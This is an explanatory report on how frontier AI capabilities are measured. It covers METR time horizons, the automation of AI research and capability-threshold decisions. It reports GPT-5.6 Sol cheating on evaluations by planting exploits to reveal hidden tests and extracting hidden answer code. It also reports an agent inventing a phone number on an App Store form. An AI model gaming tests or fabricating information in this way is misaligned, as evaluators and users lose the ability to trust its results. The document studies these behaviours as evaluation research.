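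Adding Mythos to this study would do much to settle the question of flaw-finding. Money shouldn't be an obstacle, because one search of the whole program with GPT-5.5 cost about $108. But the researchers would need Anthropic to let them run Mythos outside Anthropic's own product.

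## GPT-5.6 Sol: three estimates of the length of task it can complete

Many of the people who disagreed about Mythos Preview were comparing different versions of the model or different tests. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a single set of tasks and still got three different results. The model seemed able to complete tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

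Each figure is a time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. Many people treat these horizons as evidence of how soon AI systems could automate AI research, so a 24-fold difference between estimates matters.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person succeeded in two hours and another in eight,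 the task counts as four hours long. The professionals have never seen the code before, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours.

The model then makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program checks the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

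where p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always shorter.

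On the original set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. On the same curve, the model has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

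A model's chance of completing a task as long as its 50% horizon can be well above or below 50%, depending on the task. GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What happened with GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. For example, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would check its work. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same basic software.

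| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The first and last estimates differ by about 4.6 doublings. Horizons on METR's chart have recently doubled about every four months, so the choice of scoring rule makes about as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

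METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers any estimate unreliable. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the lowest figure depends on how well METR detects cheating, because a cheating attempt that its reviewers missed would count as a success. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the results may partly reflect those choices.

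It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The 11.3-hour estimate is compatible with that conclusion because, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes, it puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. But the time horizon did little to support the conclusion, so someone who doubts it should examine the other benchmarks.

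### What each scoring rule measures

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This measures how often the model does a task as instructed, which is what someone who wants to use it for programming needs to know. Applying the same rule to every model also keeps the chart consistent. However, a model that cheats on a task it could have solved gets the same score as one that could not solve it. The rule can therefore understate what a model can do, which is usually a worse mistake than overstating it in a test for dangerous capabilities.

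Counting cheating as success measures how often the model obtained a passing score, but it can overstate the length of task the model can complete, because each task's recorded length is the time a person needs to solve it properly. Suppose a task takes a person 20 hours to solve properly, but only one hour to solve by finding the hidden answer. A model that finds the answer has done one hour's work, but the curve counts it as 20. One can argue that finding a hole in a test environment takes real skill, and that an attacker would not care how the model reached its goal. METR could give credit for that skill without this error by treating each exploit as a separate task and timing people on it.

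Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated is a way to estimate what it could do without cheating. This treats those attempts as missing data, which is fair only if the model would otherwise have done about as well on them as on the remaining attempts.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It solves the task properly in three, fails in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those attempts (three out of five), and 80% if cheating counts as success. Any of these could be the right estimate of what the model can do without cheating:

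- If it cheats only when it is stuck, it would have failed all five attempts, and 30% is right.
- If it cheats at random, it would have solved about three of the five, and 60% is right.
- If it cheats only to save effort on attempts it would have solved anyway, 80% is right.

The first explanation seems the most natural for hard tasks, and if it is correct, discarding the attempts doubles the apparent success rate. Discarding attempts can also inflate the success rate across tasks. Suppose ten tasks each take a person 20 hours, and the model always solves the five easier ones and always cheats on the five harder ones. An evaluator who discards the cheating attempts records a 100% success rate on 20-hour tasks, although the model can properly solve only half of them. The fitted curve then has no failures at that length to lower it, so the estimated horizon rises sharply.

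This bias arises only if the model cheats more on tasks that are hard for their length, or in attempts that were going badly. If cheating depended on task length alone, discarding the attempts with cheating would make the estimate less certain but wouldn't bias it.

Further tests could show why Sol cheated, which more argument about the rules can't. METR could close the loopholes in the affected tasks, tell the model plainly not to look for hidden tests, and run those tasks again. If Sol then solved most of them, the 11.3-hour estimate would be too low; if it failed most of them, the estimate would be about right, apart from the other uncertainties in the measure. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's written reasoning, so reviewers could check how often Sol had tried to solve a task before it cheated.

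### How much depends on a few long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model usually fails. By 2026 the best models were passing so many of METR's hardest tasks that their failures no longer set a clear upper limit on that length. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more.

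By a rough calculation, changing one result could move an estimate based on five tasks fourfold. Suppose that each task takes a person 20 hours, and that a model's odds of success fall as quickly with task length as those of Opus 4.5. If the model passes two of the five, its success rate at 20 hours is 40%, which puts its 50% horizon at 10 hours. If it passes three, its horizon is 40 hours. METR's curve also uses shorter tasks, which reduces the effect, but if a model passes nearly all of those, they provide little information about where its success rate falls to 50%.

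Running the same tasks more often would help only a little, because a model tends to get the same result each time. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this figure would be about 60% if each run were independent.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, already had this problem. In early March the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest tasks are few and that METR has more often had to guess how long they take people. David Rein, Cotra's colleague at METR, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent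 acceleration that winter was real.

Nguyen and Fithian put the longest available tasks at about 30 hours. The 71-hour and 270-hour estimates for Sol are therefore longer than any task METR has, and depend on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond that length.

### Choices in the statistical model

Smaller choices also change the estimates. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. According to its research note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Recent models changed most, as one would expect, because flattening the curve of a model that passes most of the tasks moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. This correction is far smaller than the effect of how METR scores Sol's cheating.

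Changing the set of tasks can matter more. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set, and Lee puts the same model's horizon at three hours on the enlarged set.

The choice of curve shape can also greatly affect how reliable a model appears, even when the 50% horizon is the same. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If it does, its 80% horizon should be about 32% of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27.

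Nguyen and Fithian tested other curves on tasks they had left out of the fitting. Curves fit METR's data better when they didn't assume that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI systems. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both jumps look the same size on METR's chart. This mostly affects older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

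The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. For the rest, it averaged the times of only the people who succeeded. If many people gave up on a task, that average makes the task look shorter than it is, which is similar to the problem with discarding Sol's attempts.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November forum post with public code, estimated how much this matters. Taking the failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all the tasks equally moves the whole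 trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler names one possible exception that can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time could be different.

### Criticisms of the measure and METR's replies

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace most office workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. The objection to the sample is well founded for the exact number of hours, since METR typically has about four human attempts per task. It is weaker for the trend, which ErnestScribbler's checks barely changed.

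METR largely accepts the criticism that its tasks are unrealistic. They are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. It therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

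The tasks also cover only a few technical fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to others, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, though often with less reliable data. METR reports similar exponential trends in these fields but very different horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian note METR's finding that, on video-understanding tasks, the time a task takes a person was a poor guide to whether an AI system would succeed.

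In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR added Mythos Preview to the chart, Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard because a system that fails half the time isn't reliable. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. It doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. For example, the curve for Opus 4.5 implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, which METR could not verify if even one task in a hundred had a faulty check.

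In response to the worry that Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, Marcus points out that there was still plenty of room to measure improvement at the 80% success rate, where that model's horizon was about four hours. METR has many more tasks near that length than above 16 hours, so the 80% horizon is a better way to compare the newest models, although cheating would distort it too.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with company data on real work. By his calculation, AI systems completed 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that the benchmark would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Those predictions are projections from Epoch AI's general capabilities index, not measurements by METR. Naam accepts that a specialist might do some of METR's tasks up to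 ten times faster than the people METR timed. If the difference is that large, it explains most of the gap, and the messiness of real work accounts for the remaining factor of three or four. Even that smaller gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can give a model.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees of temperature do, so nobody can properly say that capability itself is growing exponentially. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is an example of unequal units. But when they estimated the models' underlying ability without converting it to hours, then rescaled the results to fit METR's chart, the two looked almost the same. The chart therefore seems to track general ability at these tasks fairly well, even where the number of hours is misleading.

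### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR stopped adding models to the original chart after Mythos Preview in May. On 20 November it published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended.

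Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These findings support Witkin's complaint that automatically scored tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard.

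The longer tasks address the shortage that made Sol's horizon so uncertain, but they bring back the problem of measuring how long humans take, because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test. Nguyen and Fithian had also warned in October that difficulty might not keep rising with length in the same way beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again there, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from 40 hours to 400. They recommend plotting each task's difficulty for AI systems against its human time, which would show where difficulty levels off.

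## How far AI systems automate AI research: company figures and outside tests

METR's November results, in which models were strong at coding and weak at judgment, bear on how much of the work of building the next model the current one can do, which AI companies now ask about their own models. Developers treat the ability to do this work as a dangerous capability because AI development could speed up beyond what people can check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how rare faults in a model's behaviour could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. A mild version of the oversight problem has already appeared at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

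OpenAI likewise writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it can't assume safety work will keep pace. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026).

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, but the company judged in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress. Both can be true because writing code is only part of research. The harder dispute is over how much of the remaining work AI can do.

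### What the companies count

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure slightly understates Claude's share, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote and the remainder includes code that ordinary programs generate automatically.

But the share of lines Claude writes doesn't measure how much time anyone saved. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, as before, and Claude adds 400 lines that nobody would otherwise have written. Claude's share is 80%, even though the engineer's own work goes no faster.

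Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

A third measure is how often Claude succeeds at the tasks that staff give it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A Claude model makes that judgment, and if it is too lenient, the reported rate is too high.

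Anthropic has been more cautious about its overall pace. Its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests, put the acceleration "well short" of a sustained doubling attributable to AI, as quoted by METR researcher Kwa (2026). The card came out in April, so it predates the figures for May.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but it makes the system less independent than the name may suggest. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of rethinking,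 and each would count as one intervention.

| Measure | Reported figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | over 80% (May) | time saved |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times the 2024 level | quality and usefulness |
| Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks | 76% (May) | any rating by people |
| OpenAI agents' running time | 3.1 workdays per human workday (mid-August) | how much useful work they did |
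| OpenAI's successful 4-to-8-hour tasks with an intervention | over half | how much help each one needed |
| Anthropic's overall pace of progress | less than doubled by AI (April) | gains from more computing power |

### How much faster coding speeds up research

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a fraction f of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

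1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If coding takes 30% of research time and becomes ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only about 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before.

The same formula gives a much larger number if AI speeds up more than coding. If people kept only the 5% of the work spent choosing a direction, and AI did everything else ten times faster, research would go 6.9 times faster. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still accelerate massively with people in charge of the overall direction.

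Amdahl's law also assumes that a project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. On that assumption, a team that works 1.37 times as fast would produce 1.37 times as much code, but Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much. Either they now use code to get results they once got in other ways, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

Kwa examined both explanations. In the simplest of Kwa's models, extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, and a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

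U = M^β,

where M is how many times as much code the researcher produces and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8. Kwa shows that this hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. It changes a good deal with β, which Kwa holds at one half while admitting to substantial uncertainty about it. If coding took only 30% of the time, U would be about 1.9.

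An increase in lines of code can overstate the increase in useful work. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers allowed to use AI wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines per task (95% interval about 1.2 to 2.6). If Claude's code is that much longer for the same function, Anthropic's eightfold increase is equivalent to about a 4.4-fold increase. Kwa's estimate falls to roughly 2 after adjusting for this and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. Engineers may also be writing tools that they enjoy building but rarely need. Kwa's central estimate for the gain from coding tools alone is about 2.5, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

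A researcher who is 2.5 times as productive still shares a limited supply of computing power with everyone else. Kwa uses AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of progress rises roughly with researcher productivity to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power fixed, making researchers 2.5 times as productive multiplies the pace by only about 1.7, and doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. So Anthropic can be right about both its code and its pace, though the exponents are an informed guess that no experiment has measured.

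Anthropic's doubling test is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so progress due to more computing power doesn't count. In one of Kwa's examples, computing power grows eightfold over two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Progress would then be about five times as fast when AI's contribution reached the doubling mark, and the people checking the models would have to keep up with all of it.

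### Two unpublished research questions

The calculations above depend on how well AI does the parts of research other than coding. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this directly with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that its authors had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answer. Those authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

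They ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access.

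The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Twelve collaborators made predictions beforehand. Of the 11 who answered a question about likely failures, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

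The research was poor. On a six-point scale, the graders gave the personality paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote up negative results. One grader objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

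More time would probably not have made the papers acceptable. The agent working on the personality question planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts were not good enough, the agents added caveats instead of trying a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could help train better research agents, but they can't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any draft.

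To check whether the agent software was to blame, they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. But like the first agent, it failed to run large enough experiments or produce anything new.

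The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. They were also co-authors of the study, whose core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews, and the logs for the paper that is now public, so that others can check their interpretation. The failures they describe are specific enough that biased scoring alone probably doesn't explain them. A more serious gap is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The study therefore shows that the agents fell short of a conference standard, but not how a person would have done in the same time.

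### Why Anthropic's experiment came out differently

In a more impressive example, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

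Anthropic's agents designed their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. An agent that can see its score after every attempt can tell when an idea has failed and try another. Kirgis's agents had no such score and had to decide what evidence would answer the question. Anthropic also found that its agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which suggests that the agents scored well partly by fitting their method to the test.

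Together, these results suggest that in mid-2026, agents could beat people at improving a metric someone else had defined, but were much worse at deciding what was worth measuring. Whether this limits AI progress depends on how much progress comes from each kind of work, which is the main question dividing Anthropic from Kirgis and colleagues. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research.

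Anthropic also has some evidence that models' research judgment is improving. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. The best model in November 2025 scored 51%.

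The 64% is easy to misread because Anthropic chose moments when the person had done badly. On 127 other moments, when the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If research consisted of equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model with those two scores about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone because both models were tested on the same moments. However, a Claude judge may favour the way newer Claude models write.

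### What a few long tasks can show

The shadow evaluations are open-world evaluations, a class described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). In these evaluations, evaluators give an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting with live services. They may help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill they are testing, and they judge the result by reading the agent's logs closely instead of relying on an average score.

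In their first such test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with five human interventions. Apple's rules or software failures made four of them necessary, and the agent caused the fifth by losing track of login details it already had. The project cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

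When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one, although it had asked for help with other missing information. This was the most worrying detail, and a pass-or-fail score would have missed it. Apple also approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so publication in the App Store was a weaker standard than it sounds.

A small sample can show that something is possible. One documented success was enough for Kapoor and colleagues to warn Apple, four weeks before publishing, that agents may soon submit apps in large numbers. Evaluators can also afford to spend thousands of dollars on a single attempt, which they could hardly do for each of hundreds of benchmark tasks.

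Studies with so few runs are unreliable for ranking models or estimating how often a model succeeds, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. They are also weak evidence that something is impossible. By the calculation used earlier for failed hacking attempts, two rejections in two attempts are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 78%. The evidence against the agents in the Kirgis study therefore comes more from the logs, which show the same mistakes in every run, than from the two scores.

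Even people who read closely can find what they expect to find. Kirgis's co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgment or had just stuck to their first conclusions. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators state beforehand what skill they are testing, record every intervention, publish the logs and report the cost. Stating the skill would have helped with an earlier project in which Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. People disagreed about the result because they were answering different questions. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a compiler well below professional quality.

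### How well people judge their own speed-up

Another approach is to survey people who use AI every day, since outside tests can be slow and company data can be hard to interpret. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason for caution. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but according to Kwa's summary, it had made them about 20% slower on average. The trial doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now, because the models are long out of date and some of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools. It is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds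 them up or slows them down.

The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the fourfold gain they reported would really be about 2.7-fold, close to Kwa's estimate. That agreement may be a coincidence, because nobody knows whether the error grows or shrinks as the tools improve. Anthropic itself expects the true gain was somewhat below fourfold. By Greenblatt's formula, a real fourfold gain would slightly more than double the pace of progress, so the poll and the system card are consistent only if the staff overestimated their gain or the formula overstates the effect on progress.

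In a follow-up survey by METR, engineers and researchers reported working about twice as fast with AI on average. METR could not check this with another trial of the same kind, because developers had become too unwilling to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that they find the tools valuable, but it also prevents the comparison that had exposed the earlier mistake. If only people who gain little from AI agree to work without it, a trial will understate how useful the tools are.

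### The survey behind the Claude Opus 4.6 decision

Anthropic also used a staff survey to make a safety decision. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Most of its tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether the model could do such a researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Five of the 16 participants at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and reported in the system card that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

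METR (2026) found that this was not quite accurate. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct the error. More accurately, 15 people thought the model unlikely to meet the threshold, some of them only after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

Anthropic followed up only with employees who gave worrying answers, so those who gave reassuring answers because they misread the question had no chance to correct them. Corrections could therefore only make the result more reassuring. Questioning everyone would have reduced this problem. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received and rated the issue minor.

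METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who each thought it was 1%, and a company would presumably want to act differently in the two cases. Staff also read in the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether stricter protections were necessary, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1%.

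METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from the model automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating a whole field. That is a reasonable basis for a judgment in May, but Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model in February. Soon after the release, the blogger thezvi similarly wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the decision was right, but that the process behind it was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a later model.

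### What to measure next

The most useful measurement for settling the remaining disagreement would compare the research results of teams that differ only in the AI they use. More figures on lines of code or agent running time won't settle it, because both sides expect those figures to rise. People who think most research is routine expect overall progress to speed up with them, while people who think judgment is the bottleneck expect it to barely speed up.

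A company could make that comparison when it has a new model for internal use. It would randomly choose which research teams get the model a few months early, let the others keep the previous one, and give all teams the same computing power. Nobody would have to work without AI, which avoids the problem that stopped METR. The company would measure how long each team takes to produce an improvement that it adopts in its main training run, as judged by people who don't know which model the team used. Unlike counting lines of code, this measure would reflect the work of choosing good ideas and abandoning bad ones.

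By a rough calculation, 20 teams in each group would be enough to detect a large effect. If about two-thirds of teams finish within a factor of 1.8 of the typical time, a true doubling of speed would be about 3.6 standard errors from zero. A 1.37-fold increase in speed would be only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, so the company would need more teams or several rounds to detect it reliably. The trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next. Teams with the new model might also share its results with the other teams.

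METR suggests tracking algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model to the same level. This would cover the longer trend. Suppose the computing power needed normally falls to a third each year. If research went 1.37 times as fast, it would fall to between a quarter and a fifth, and if research went twice as fast, to a ninth. The company would also have to publish its spending on staff and experiments, because more of either can raise efficiency without help from AI. If efficiency improved much faster than that spending could explain, and the teams with the newer model also finished much sooner, it would be hard to argue that judgment is still holding progress back.

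## Decisions made when a dangerous capability could not be ruled out

The trials that would best settle whether a model has a dangerous capability take months, and a developer usually has to choose the model's protections before any results are available. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each strengthened protections because they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, even though they hadn't shown that the model had one.

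Those decisions were fairly sound. Even someone who thought the danger very unlikely could have agreed with them if the possible harm was large enough compared with the burden of the safeguards. A decision needs more explanation when the company saw high scores but judged stronger protections unnecessary.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a capability threshold. If the model misses a performance target, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the capability. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so it requires reliable success on harder tasks and usually involves a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-out evaluations, which are easier to run.

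A test that is good for ruling out danger is usually poor for confirming it, and vice versa. For example, a quiz might be passed by 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones, and a demanding trial by 40% of dangerous models and only 2% of harmless ones. The table shows how likely someone should think it is that a model is dangerous after each result, if their initial estimate was 20%.

| Test | After a fail | After a pass |
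|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 3% | 28% |
| Demanding trial | 13% | 83% |

It is reassuring when a model fails a quiz, but a pass is only weak evidence of danger. Once models pass all the quizzes, a developer no longer has an easy way to rule out the capability, and it may not yet have run a test hard enough to show that the models have it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold.

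While a dangerous capability can't be ruled out, the protections a model gets depend on who has the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached the capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. If a developer had to add these protections only after someone demonstrated the danger, the same inconclusive scores would have led to a release without them.

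A developer can try to meet this burden with the comparisons in the Frontier Model Forum's guide. It would start by comparing the new model with an older one it already judged safe, and move on to simulated attacks only if it has to. If one comparison doesn't establish that the new model is safe, the developer may decide that adding safeguards is easier than trying the next one.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

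Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company had to decide whether two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, needed these protections.

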